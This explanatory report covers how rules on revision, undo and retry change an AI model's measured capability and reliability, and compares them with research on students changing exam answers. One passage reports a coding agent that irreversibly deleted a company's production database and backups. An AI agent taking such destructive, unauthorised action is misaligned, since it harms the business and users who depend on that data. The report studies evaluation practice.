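# How permitting revision and backtracking changes measured AI capability and reliability

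## What it means to let a model go back

An evaluation measures how well an AI system does a set of tasks under fixed conditions. One condition that often goes unstated is whether the system may go back. It might be allowed to reconsider before answering, change an answer it has already given, undo an action, or restart the task. An evaluation's revision rule covers what the system may go back and change, how often, and with what information.

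This report concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions and write code. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the output. Ordinary software around every agent executes its commands, stores its notes and often decides what happens after a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the harness and counts retry and recovery logic as part of it. Part of the revision rule may therefore belong to the harness rather than the model, so a score quoted as the model's own may partly reflect the harness.

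### One task under five rules

Suppose a faulty import has filled a shop's order database with duplicates, and an agent must delete them without deleting genuine orders. The agent's first script is correct in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it also deletes genuine orders from customers who bought the same thing twice. These numbers are made up to illustrate how much the rule on backtracking can change the agent's score.

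| Revision rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent writes a script and runs it, and nothing after that counts | 60% |
| The agent rereads its script once before running it, with no new information | 62% |
| A check exposes any bad deletion, and the agent restores a backup and tries once more | 80% |
| The agent gets five fresh attempts, and one success is enough | 99% |
| The agent gets five fresh attempts, and all five must succeed | 8% |

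The agent is the same in every case. The 62% figure follows if rereading fixes a fifth of the bad scripts and breaks a tenth of the good ones. The 80% figure follows if the second try works half the time. Each of the five fresh attempts is assumed to have an independent 60% chance of success.

Measured scores can change by about as much. *AEROS* (2026), which describes an operating architecture for embodied agents such as robots, includes a test in which one step was designed to fail half the time. With no second attempt, 49 of 100 trials succeeded. Allowing one retry raised that to 79, and adding a recovery action that reset the faulty state raised it to 100. A reset could fix this fault, so the perfect score probably reflects the choice of fault as much as the agent's ability.

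### Four ways of going back

A model backtracks when, before answering, it abandons a line of reasoning and resumes from an earlier point. A reasoning model does this inside its trace, so a grader who looks only at final answers never sees it. The model gets no external feedback, such as a test result or an error message, unless it can use tools while it reasons. Evaluators seldom think of backtracking as something they permit or forbid, but they limit it whenever they cap the length of the trace. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave Phi-4-reasoning-plus 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. On 650 of them, the first trace hit the cap before the model had finished.

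Changing a submitted answer is different because the evaluator can score the first answer. The model sees the question and its answer again, then keeps the answer or replaces it. It may receive external feedback before doing so. Results with and without this feedback differ so much that the two cases are discussed separately below.

An agent that has acted on the world may need to undo the action by restoring the environment to its earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, since the context is only data, but the world can be restored only as far as the actions taken allow. A delivered email, for example, can't be unsent. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on which interface the agent uses. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database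 of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explained that the agent had sent the deletion through Railway's programming interface, where it took effect at once and could not be undone. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours, so testing the agent there would not have reproduced the conditions it faced. Railway later recovered the data and added the same 48-hour window to the programming interface.

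Methods of undoing work also differ in whether they leave the agent a record of the failure. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a rollback, which restores both the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn, from a resume, which restores the tools to just before the failed call and keeps the error notice. After a rollback, the agent has no record of the error unless the harness supplies one, and it may well do the same thing again.

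The last way of going back is to retry the task. In an independent retry, the agent starts again with no memory of the previous attempt and gets no feedback. The evaluation usually still relies on feedback, because someone has to know that the first attempt failed before allowing another. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent made 449 scored first attempts at fixing real bugs in Python programs, and 268 passed. A plain retry then fixed 29.8% of the 181 failures. Counting those as successes raises the pass rate from about 60% to about 72%, but only for a user whose tests are good enough to identify the failures.

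### Revision with and without external feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without getting any new information about whether that answer was right. If a grader points out the errors instead, a rise in accuracy shows that the model can fix errors but not that it can find them.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reanalyses a small experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly. After one round of intrinsic self-correction, it had 183 right. When the experimenters instead used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise, it had 195. Much of the answer key's advantage came from keeping the model from revising answers that were already right. Since none of those could become wrong, the gain from 191 to 195 must consist of exactly four corrected answers.

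The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no work showing that models could improve their answers in general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback, although revision worked well where reliable external feedback was available. It allowed for exceptions in tasks with unusually favourable properties, and later results suggest that these exceptions deserve more attention. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on satisfiability problems, in which a solver must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7% with no outside help. A model's ability to check its own work seems to partly substitute for external feedback, but not on questions where checking an answer is as hard as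 finding one.

External feedback varies in strength, and the weakest useful form is a bare verdict of right or wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), telling models only whether their first answer was right raised accuracy over unaided self-reflection by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). Even a bare verdict reveals part of the answer, because the questions had four options. A model told that its first choice is wrong can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time without understanding anything new.

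Agents can also get feedback without a grader. In the *SREGym* (2026) benchmark, agents repair failing computer systems without being told whether their diagnosis is correct. They can still find out, because the failure persists after a wrong fix. One agent, Stratus running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. This seems to be the fairest kind of feedback to allow in a test, since an agent doing the real job would have it too, whereas almost no user could supply a verdict from an answer key.

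### Four outcomes and two rates

Revision affects a model's score only when it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that revision turns right, and the damage rate, d, is the share of right answers that it turns wrong.

Let a be accuracy before revision. Of the right answers, a fraction 1 − d survives. Of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − a of the total, a fraction r becomes right. Therefore

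accuracy after one revision = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r.

Subtracting a gives the change, (1 − a)r − ad. The change is positive when r is greater than a(r + d), which is to say when

a < r/(r + d).

The 62% in the database example comes from r = 0.2 and d = 0.1. At those rates, a model with 60 right answers out of 100 loses 6 of them and repairs 8 of its 40 wrong ones, which leaves it at 62. A model with 80 right answers loses 8 and repairs 4 of its 20 wrong ones, and falls to 76. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of 0.2/0.3, or 66.7%. Both models revise equally well by either rate, but the more accurate one gets worse because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair.

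Zhang's counts include a real case much like this. The second benchmark here, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. All three models revised without external feedback. The break-even points are calculated from the measured rates.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right to right | Wrong to wrong | r | d | Accuracy before and after | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
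| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 186 | 708 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 17.4%, 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 2,762 | 227 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 89.3%, 88.2% | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 96 | 40 | 2,767 | 367 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 85.8%, 87.6% | 94% |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one damaged a far smaller share of its right answers but still lost accuracy, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. OLMo repaired a smaller share than either but gained accuracy because it left most of its right answers unchanged. Strong models tend to face the larger Llama's problem, since they have few wrong answers to repair. Reitich calculates that a model at 75% accuracy needs a repair rate three times its damage rate to break even, and a model at 95% needs one nineteen times its damage rate.

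A rise in accuracy can also conceal behaviour that looks more like guessing twice than correcting errors. Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. We can calculate from their figures that the model abandoned about 77% of its right answers and corrected about 12% of its wrong ones.

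Several groups have published this model for language models under different names. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng state that a model should revise only when the ratio of its repair rate to its damage rate exceeds a/(1 − a), which is the break-even condition rearranged. Reitich derived the same identity independently and credits them, and Zhang also uses it. Their agreement is unsurprising because the derivation takes only four lines of algebra.

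Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended this to repeated revision. If r and d stay the same from round to round, accuracy converges on r/(r + d) regardless of where it started. With the rates from the worked example, that limit is 66.7%. The model that started at 60% rises to 62% and then 63.4%, while the one that started at 80% falls to 76% and then 73.2%. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which is slightly misleading because a model that starts above it declines towards it. Enough rounds of unaided revision would also erase the difference between two models that share the same rates, which is awkward for evaluators.

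For one set of answers, marked before and after one revision, the formula is true by definition. Applying the same r and d to another round, another set of questions or another model assumes that the rates stay constant. That assumption has decent support across rounds. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single revision and found that the predicted curve closely matched five rounds of actual revision, on eight models and eight datasets. However, their procedure showed the model only its latest answer each time, and a model that could see all its earlier answers might behave differently.

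The rates are less stable across question sets. Reitich predicted how accurately one model would answer arithmetic problems after seeing another's worked solution. When the mix of simple and deeply nested problems changed, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points using a single pair of rates and 3.8 points using separate rates for each depth. The rates also depend on what information the model receives. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received material written by another model. The wording of the request can change the rates too. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, which turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

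Assuming that one model's rates apply to another is even harder to defend. The questions a strong model gets wrong are presumably the difficult ones, so its repair rate should be lower than a weak model's, and it may be less likely to change its right answers to wrong ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) separates detecting, locating and correcting an error, and two models could have the same repair rate for different reasons. The claim that revision helps a 60% model and hurts an 80% model therefore assumes that both have the same rates, and the effect on any actual pair has to be measured.

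### Capability, reliability and the two ways to be misled

Capability is what a system can achieve under favourable conditions, and reliability is how consistently it succeeds, without causing harm, under the conditions of use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Accuracy can rise even as consistency, as they measure it, falls. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that goes from always failing to succeeding half the time drops from a perfect 1 to 0. Whether a headline number reflects capability or reliability depends on how repeated attempts are counted. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds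 (pass@k) is closer to a measure of capability, while the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is closer to a measure of reliability.

The ability to recover from a fault is partly separate from the ability to complete an ordinary task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends testing any system that acts on its surroundings for recoverability as well as for consistency and safety. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recoverability by pairing ordinary runs with runs that contain a fault. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the ordinary task in 389 of 480 cases (81%) and recovered from the fault in 82 of those 389 (21%). The confidence interval for the recovery rate is very wide, from 3% to 44%, but even its upper end is far below 81%.

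An unsuitable revision rule can make an evaluation overstate or understate what a model can do. For example, someone using a model to break into a computer network would let it revise its answers, so an evaluation that accepts only the first answer may miss a dangerous capability. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) illustrates the possible gap in a harmless field, where models turned reasoning problems into logic programs for a solver to run. The models averaged 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with it, making 2.18 revisions on average.

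Suppose instead that a company is deciding whether to put an agent in charge of a live database. A test environment that lets the agent undo everything may hide unreliability that real use would expose. *AquaMend* (2026), a recovery method for embodied agents, reached a success rate of 0.999 in episodes where every action was reversible. In 1,200 episodes with irreversible actions, its success rate was 0.500, and it escalated in half the episodes because no rollback could repair what had happened. Escalating is arguably the right response there, but a buyer who had seen only the 0.999 would not have expected the agent to escalate so often.

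Counting a task as solved if at least one of five fresh attempts succeeds suits a patient intruder, who can keep trying, fairly well, but it suits the shop with the duplicate orders badly, because the shop has only one database and a failed attempt can leave errors in it.

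## What exam records show about changing answers

Educational researchers began counting repaired answers (wrong to right) and damaged answers (right to wrong) in the 1920s to find out whether students gain or lose marks by changing answers in multiple-choice exams. Their records cover tens of thousands of people, many of whom had a lot at stake. The researchers also ran into a problem of interpretation that arises when reading logs of a model's revisions.

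### How the studies count changes

An optical scanner can detect erased marks as well as final ones on a paper exam's bubble sheet, and a computer exam's log records every selection. Researchers use these records to find the first and final answer to each question and sort the pairs into the four outcomes described above. When a question has more than two options, they can also see switches from one wrong option to another, which leave the score unchanged.

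The counts depend on what researchers include. Kim (2019) points out in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams* that a student who marks A, switches to B and then returns to A leaves an erased B, which researchers may mistake for the first answer. Such cases are probably rare, since multiple corrections made up 2.5% of the changes in a 1929 study. How researchers treat quick corrections matters more. In *Beyond the Bubble*, Hardy, Kostal and colleagues (2026) had students go through the same questions twice and found that they changed 5.5% of their answers on the second pass. When the researchers instead recorded every click within a single pass, students changed their selection on 17.5% of questions. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of change even when students behave the same way.

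### Gains from changing and the belief in first instincts

Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger reviewed 33 studies in 1984, and none found that test takers did worse because they changed answers, according to Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues. In a survey of faculty at Texas A&M University, however, 55% thought that changing an answer was likely to lower a student's score, and 16% thought it would raise the score.

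In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), Kruger, Wirtz and Miller tried to explain the belief that it is better to stick with a first answer. They began with the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois, on which coders found 3,291 changed answers. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was about half a question per student, which is easy to miss in one's own results.

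The researchers' explanation is that people regret a harmful change more than a failure to make a helpful one, and so remember it better. Students who imagined both mistakes rated switching away from a right answer as more foolish and regrettable than sticking with a wrong one, although each costs one mark. In another experiment, participants answered hard questions from admissions tests and could pick two answers when unsure, noting which had been their first instinct. They did better when they switched than when they stuck, but remembered the reverse. In a final experiment, participants watched a mock quiz show designed so that always switching and always sticking produced the same number of right answers. Those who watched the contestant who switched were more frustrated, and the more frustrated they were, the more harmful they remembered the strategy being.

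The belief that changing answers hurts has been slow to fade. In *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, 83% of the directors surveyed had heard it at some point, and about half did not know whether it was true.

Classroom exams do not show whether changing answers still helps when people have prepared for months and professionals have written the questions. In 2015, Liu and colleagues studied this using more than 17,000 verbal and quantitative sections of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a computer-based admissions test for postgraduate study, taken by students in 12 countries. According to Sparks (2015), in *Assessment Report Roundup*, 95% of the students changed an answer or skipped a question and came back to it. Among those who changed answers, 83% raised their quantitative score and 68% their verbal score, and stronger students gained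 more.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and employed the researchers, had a commercial interest in the result. ETS's *Your First Instinct May Not Always Be Correct on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2015) promotes the freedom to go back as a selling point of the test. It also reports that nobody who skipped a question lost marks by answering it later, but this was inevitable because a blank earns nothing. The figures for changed answers are informative, and they agree with research from elsewhere.

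The largest study of this kind, *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019), followed 27,830 people taking Step 2 of the United States medical licensing examination. Computer logs distinguished returning to a question from changing its answer. The researchers ignored changes made before the examinee moved on to another question, which removed most accidental clicks. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average examinee returned to 16 questions and changed the answer to only 1.4 of them. Of those who changed at least one answer, 45% gained marks and 28% lost them. The average gain over all examinees was 0.4 percentage points.

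| Result on the whole exam | Questions revisited | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Helpful changes per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 14.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.44 |
| Low (failed) | 12.1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

*Average number of questions per examinee in one block, from Ouyang and colleagues.*

The high scorers made more helpful changes than the low scorers and no more harmful ones. If all examinees had the same repair and damage rates, the high scorers would have gained least, because they had fewer mistakes to fix. Their repair rate must therefore have been higher, even though their mistakes were presumably on harder questions. Time may explain some of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that weaker examinees needed more of the hour to finish and had less left to review their answers.

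Changing an answer more than once seems to add little. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, 72 of 79 students changed at least one answer and gained an average of 1.4 points on a 78-question exam. Nineteen students changed an answer more than once, and the later changes gained them an average of 0.11 points. Most of these later changes went from one wrong option to another, which suggests that the students recognized their answer was wrong but didn't know the right one.

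### The dispute over the 2011 result

Van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara challenged this literature in *A Paradox in the Study of the Benefits of Test Item Review* (2011). They argued that a simple count of changes ignores differences in ability between the people making them. They instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates a person's chance of answering correctly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. They applied it to the answers of 2,555 third-grade pupils to 65 mathematics questions. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by almost eight to one (11,543 to 1,454), but the model showed "substantial losses due to changing initial responses for all ability levels".

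*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) presented this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population reverses within each of its groups. For instance, a treatment can look good overall and still be worse for both men and women if one sex both recovers more often and receives the treatment more often.

Simpson's paradox cannot explain how every ability group could have lost marks by changing answers while the total rose. The paradox affects rates and correlations, where groups carry different weights in different comparisons, but marks are added together. The pupils as a whole gained 10,089 right answers by changing, so the groups' gains and losses must sum to that number, however the pupils are divided. If every group had lost marks, the total would have been negative. The claimed losses would therefore have to concern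 something other than the effect of the changes on pupils' scores.

Bridgeman (2012) reanalysed the same data and replied to the claim in *A Simple Answer to a Simple Question on Changing Answers*. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Bridgeman reported that 76% of examinees had improved their scores by changing answers. Van der Linden and his co-authors conceded in an erratum that misaligned data files had made their analysis flawed. When they ran the model again on corrected files, it did not converge, meaning that the fitting procedure never settled on stable estimates, so they had no result in either direction. Kievit and colleagues' article came out after Bridgeman's reply but treats the original finding as sound, so the claim can still reach readers who never see the erratum.

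Kim (2018), in *Apples to Oranges*, confirmed with the original authors that the error did not affect the table of raw counts. Based on those counts, pupils' accuracy rose from 59.0% before changes to 65.0% after them. The repair rate was 16.9% and the damage rate was 1.5%.

### Changing an answer and being allowed to review it

Kim argues that the two sides in the dispute had never agreed on whose answers they meant. Kim treats each pupil as having two possible results on a question, one from changing the first answer and one from keeping it. The effect of changing is the difference between the two. Only one of them happens, but the multiple-choice format sometimes reveals the other. Keeping an answer leaves it as right or wrong as it was, and changing a right answer always makes it wrong. The only unknown result is that of changing a wrong answer the pupil kept.

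On one question from a statewide fifth-grade mathematics test, the effect of changing answers depends greatly on which pupils are considered. Of 69,785 pupils, 971 changed their answer. Of these, 740 went from wrong to right, 111 from right to wrong, and 120 from one wrong answer to another, so changing clearly helped this group overall. Among the rest, 60,086 kept a right answer and 8,728 kept a wrong one. If they had all been made to change, 51,358 more would have lost the mark than gained it, even if every wrong answer had been corrected.

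Changing answers therefore helped the people who did it and would have hurt most of those who didn't. Kim offers this as a way to reconcile the older studies with the 2011 paper, although its authors had already withdrawn the conflicting finding. The result is more useful for showing that an overall effect of changing answers has no practical meaning, since no exam board would order candidates to change their answers. A board can only let them review their answers and decide for themselves.

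The effect of reviewing answers depends on which ones people change as a result, so it can differ from the average effect of changing an answer. Even if switching would help the average person in a group, review could still lower the group's scores by mainly prompting people whose first answer was right to switch.

### What answer sheets can prove about reviewing

In the 2019 paper, Kim asks how much answer sheets alone can show about reviewing. As before, each pupil has two possible results on a question, here one with review and one without. A pupil who doesn't review keeps the first answer, so the first answers on the sheets give every pupil's result without review. The results with review are harder to recover. A changed answer shows that the pupil reviewed it, but an unchanged answer could come from a pupil who reviewed it and kept it or from one who never reviewed it.

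Write WR for the share of pupils who went from wrong to right, and RW for the share who went from right to wrong. All other reviewers ended where they began, so

effect on those who reviewed = (WR − RW) / (share of pupils who reviewed).

The sheet doesn't show what share of test-takers reviewed their answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. But that share must be positive, so the effect has the same sign as WR − RW. If helpful changes outnumber harmful ones, that proves review helped on average, but only for those who chose to do it.

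Extending the result to everyone means adding the pupils who didn't review. Some of them had a wrong answer that they would have corrected if they had looked again. Call their share of all pupils c. Others had a right answer that they would have spoiled, and s stands for their share. Then

effect on everyone = WR − RW + c − s.

The data don't show c or s directly, but they do set an upper limit on each. The share c can't exceed the share of pupils who gave the same wrong answer both times (those who switched between wrong answers had reviewed), and s can't exceed the share who were right both times.

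These limits are very loose. In the disputed third-grade data, pupils were right both times on 58.1% of answers and wrong both times on 34.1%, and the observed changes produced a net gain of 6.1 points. Universal review could therefore have lowered accuracy by as much as 52 points, if it had spoiled every unchanged right answer, or raised it by as much as about 40, if it had corrected every unchanged wrong one. Both extremes are absurd, but ruling them out requires a judgement about people that can't be made from the answer sheets alone.

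Kim makes such a judgement by assuming that c is larger than s, meaning that among pupils who didn't review, more would have corrected a mistake than would have introduced one. This raises the lower limit to WR − RW, which is 6.1 points in the third-grade example. Answer sheets can't be used to test the assumption because it compares two groups defined by what they would have done if they had reviewed. Kim defends it by arguing that examinees generally try to raise their scores.

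Kim applied the method to the answer sheets of 71,902 fourth-grade pupils who took a 53-question mathematics test. Without the assumption, the range of possible effects on all pupils included zero for every question. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones on 52 questions. On those questions, review helped the pupils who did it, and under the assumption it would have helped pupils in general.

Question 38 was the exception. On it, 595 pupils changed a wrong answer to the right one and 1,238 changed the right answer to a wrong one, so reviewing lowered reviewers' scores on average. Even with Kim's assumption, the effect across all pupils could be positive or negative. The text of the question isn't public, and Kim doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps one of the wrong options looked more convincing on a second reading. The pupils who switched to a wrong answer were presumably trying their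 best, so good intentions seem a weak guarantee that c exceeds s.

There is also a more general reason to doubt Kim's assumption. People are more likely to skip review when they feel sure, so the answers they leave alone are probably more accurate than the ones they revisit. Suppose 90 of 100 unreviewed answers are right. If review corrected two of the ten wrong answers but spoiled three of the right ones, the score would fall by one, even though review fixed 20% of the mistakes and spoiled only about 3% of the right answers. This is the break-even condition from the previous section, applied to unreviewed answers. Kim's assumption may well hold in ordinary exams, where review seems to spoil few right answers, but it becomes less safe as first answers become more accurate.

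Exam records also can't show what would happen if an exam board banned review. In Kim's comparison, pupils without review were free to go back but didn't. Pupils who knew from the start that they couldn't go back might read more carefully and spend longer on each question. Measuring that response requires an experiment that assigns people to exams with or without review.

### How people choose which answers to revisit

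Examinees choose which answers to change. This selection makes the records hard to interpret, but it is also the likely source of the gains. Examinees in the medical licensing study kept their answer on 91% of the questions they revisited. If people can tell which of their answers are doubtful, they can correct mistakes while putting few right answers at risk.

Hardy and colleagues tested this with 105 undergraduates who read part of a geology textbook, answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. After a short distraction, they saw the questions and their answers again and could change them. Each point of confidence above a student's own average was associated with roughly double the odds that the answer was right and 45% lower odds that the student would change it. Half of the 46 changes went from wrong to right and 17% from right to wrong. Scores rose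 by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

A second experiment with 298 students showed a weaker link, with the odds of a change falling by 27% per point of confidence. This result is also harder to interpret because students rated their confidence on the same page where they chose and changed their answers, so a change might have affected the rating rather than the other way round.

In both experiments, half of the students also had to explain their answers in writing. On the second pass of the first experiment, explaining made students take almost seven times as long per question. Hardy and colleagues did not find sufficient evidence that it improved accuracy, made confidence a better guide to accuracy, or changed how often students revised. Asking people to justify an answer apparently doesn't add much to the doubts they already have.

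Similar results come from real exams. In *The instinct fallacy* (Feather, Zmuda and colleagues, 2015), undergraduates tracked their performance on each question of a multiple-choice exam and noted any revisions. Couchman, one of the researchers, described the results in The Conversation. In one study, students marked each answer as known or as a guess. Most revised answers were right, and on the questions students were least sure about, the first answers they kept were wrong more than half the time. In another study, students rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the answers they chose to keep were right more often than not. Revising and keeping answers both worked because students chose the right questions for each.

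The students' judgement was much worse after the exam. In the study where revisions had helped, most students said afterwards that a first choice was more likely to be right than a revised one. Couchman advises students to write down a confidence rating with each answer, since people forget how sure they were as soon as they move to the next question.

### From exam takers to language models

The method works for models with little change, as Zhang's counts in the previous section illustrate. Models also avoid some of the obstacles Kim faced, because an evaluator can save a model's state after its first answer and continue from there both with and without a review, while a pupil can only do one or the other. Outcomes may vary between runs, but the evaluator can average over repeated runs. Each answer then has a measured result under both rules, so c and s no longer have to be assumed. The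 evaluator still has to run a separate test in which the model knows beforehand that it can't go back, in case that knowledge changes its first answer.

The selection problem carries over too, and it can mislead in both directions. If an agent decides for itself when to recheck its work, and its logs show many more repaired mistakes than new ones, they show a benefit only for the work it chose to revisit. A rule that made it recheck everything might do harm. An experiment that tells a model to reconsider every answer includes answers the model might have left alone, so a lower score doesn't show that the model would lose marks if it were free to choose. In the small GPT-4 experiment that Reitich reanalysed, reviewing every answer lowered the score, while reviewing only the wrong ones, picked out with the answer key, raised it.

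How much people benefit from changing answers is a poor guide to how much a model would. Even among people, the benefit ranges from about 1.5 helpful changes per harmful one in the medical licensing exam to almost eight in the third-grade data. Some of it must come from correcting misread questions, bubbles filled in on the wrong line and rushed answers, and a model is unlikely to make these mistakes at the same rate. A later question may also remind a student of something that helps with an earlier one, but a model that answers each question in a separate conversation gets no such help. Kim warns against applying results from paper exams directly even to people taking exams on computers.

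## What happens when exam rules allow or forbid review

A tester can give some people a test that allows review and others a test that forbids it. Comparing the two groups can measure things that can't be learned from exam records, including any effect of the rule on first answers.

### Experiments that allow or forbid review

Vispoel (2000), in *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests*, found no statistically significant difference in scores or measurement error between people who could review their answers and people who couldn't. Those who could review changed 3.6% of their answers, making 2.25 helpful changes for every harmful one. Allowing review increased testing time by 35%. An earlier experiment by Vispoel (1998), in *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computer-adaptive and Self-adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, had similar results, with review increasing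 testing time by 41%.

*The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency* (Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright, 1992) reports a larger experiment that did find a difference. The researchers randomly assigned 712 students preparing for a medical technology certification exam to two groups, and all of them had to answer each question as it came up. The researchers told 220 students that they could review everything at the end, and told the other 492 that they would have only one chance at each question. The review group finished with an average ability of 0.24 logits, against 0.16 for the others. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and a gain of 0.08 logits raises a 50% chance of success to 52%.

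Most of that gap existed before anyone had changed an answer. The review group's average was 0.22 when the students reached the end of the test, and their changes added only about 0.03. Lunz and colleagues suggest that students who know they can go back feel more in control and consider each question more carefully. Extra care by the students who couldn't go back would have narrowed the gap. Chance is also a plausible explanation. Judging by the spread of the scores, a gap of 0.06 between groups of this size would occur about one time in seven even if the rule had no effect on first answers.

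The same arithmetic weakens the findings of no difference. If changing answers adds 0.03 logits and people differ by about 0.5, an experiment needs roughly 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Comparing each person's score before and after review is far more sensitive, but it misses any effect the rule has on first answers.

*Psychometric and psychological effects of review on computerized fixed and adaptive tests* (Olea, Revuelta and colleagues, 2000) compared scores before and after review on a 20-question English vocabulary test taken by Spanish psychology students. Among the 92 who were allowed to review, the average number of correct answers rose from 12.3 to 12.9. Measurement error didn't change significantly. Anxiety fell during the session in this group and rose in the group that couldn't review.

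These students changed 13.5% of their answers, far more than in the other experiments, possibly because of the time limit. They had 15 seconds per question at first and another 15 during review, and their average testing time rose by 52%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra time rather than the freedom to go back. Separating the two effects would require a third group with 30 seconds per question and no review. The same problem arises whenever a language model that is allowed to revise can also write more text than one that is not.

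### How an adaptive test works

Lunz and colleagues used a computerised adaptive test, in which a program chooses the questions to suit each examinee. It works as follows.

1. The program starts with a question of middling difficulty, or one at the pass mark.
2. After a right answer it chooses a harder question, and after a wrong answer an easier one.
3. It re-estimates the examinee's ability after every answer and looks for a question the examinee has about an even chance of getting right.
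4. It stops after a fixed number of questions, or once the estimate is precise enough.

Since the program aims for an even chance, strong and weak examinees may both get about half their questions right. The score has to take account of how hard those questions were. In the simplest model, an examinee of ability b answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

p = e^(b − d) / (1 + e^(b − d)).

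If an examinee has probability p of answering a question correctly, the information the question provides about their ability is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. A question they have a 90% chance of answering correctly provides only 0.09, so it takes almost three of these to replace one well-matched question. Adaptive tests can be short because they choose well-matched questions.

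Review interferes with an adaptive test because the program chooses each question based on earlier answers. If an examinee goes back and corrects several answers, the program will have underestimated their ability and chosen later questions that were too easy to measure it well. With honest examinees, the effect is small. Students in the 1992 experiment changed about two answers out of 96 on average, which reduced the test's efficiency by 1%, a loss that half an extra question per student would have made up. Three students moved from failing to passing, and all three were so close to the pass mark that neither result was certain.

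### Failing on purpose

The main worry about allowing review has always been manipulation, not honest changes. In 1993 Wainer described a strategy in which the examinee deliberately answers questions wrongly, receives easier and easier ones, and corrects all the answers at the end.

The strategy can backfire because the scoring accounts for question difficulty. Suppose an examinee with a true ability of 1 answers every question wrong on purpose and so receives 30 questions of difficulty −3. When the examinee goes back to correct the answers, the chance of getting each one right is 98%, and the chance of getting all 30 right is 58%. The usual scoring method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. If all 30 answers are right, there is no such ability, because a higher one always makes them more probable, so the program has to substitute a ceiling,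 which might be 3.5. But if one answer is wrong, the estimate is −3 + ln(29/1), or 0.37, well below the true ability. A second wrong answer lowers it to −0.36.

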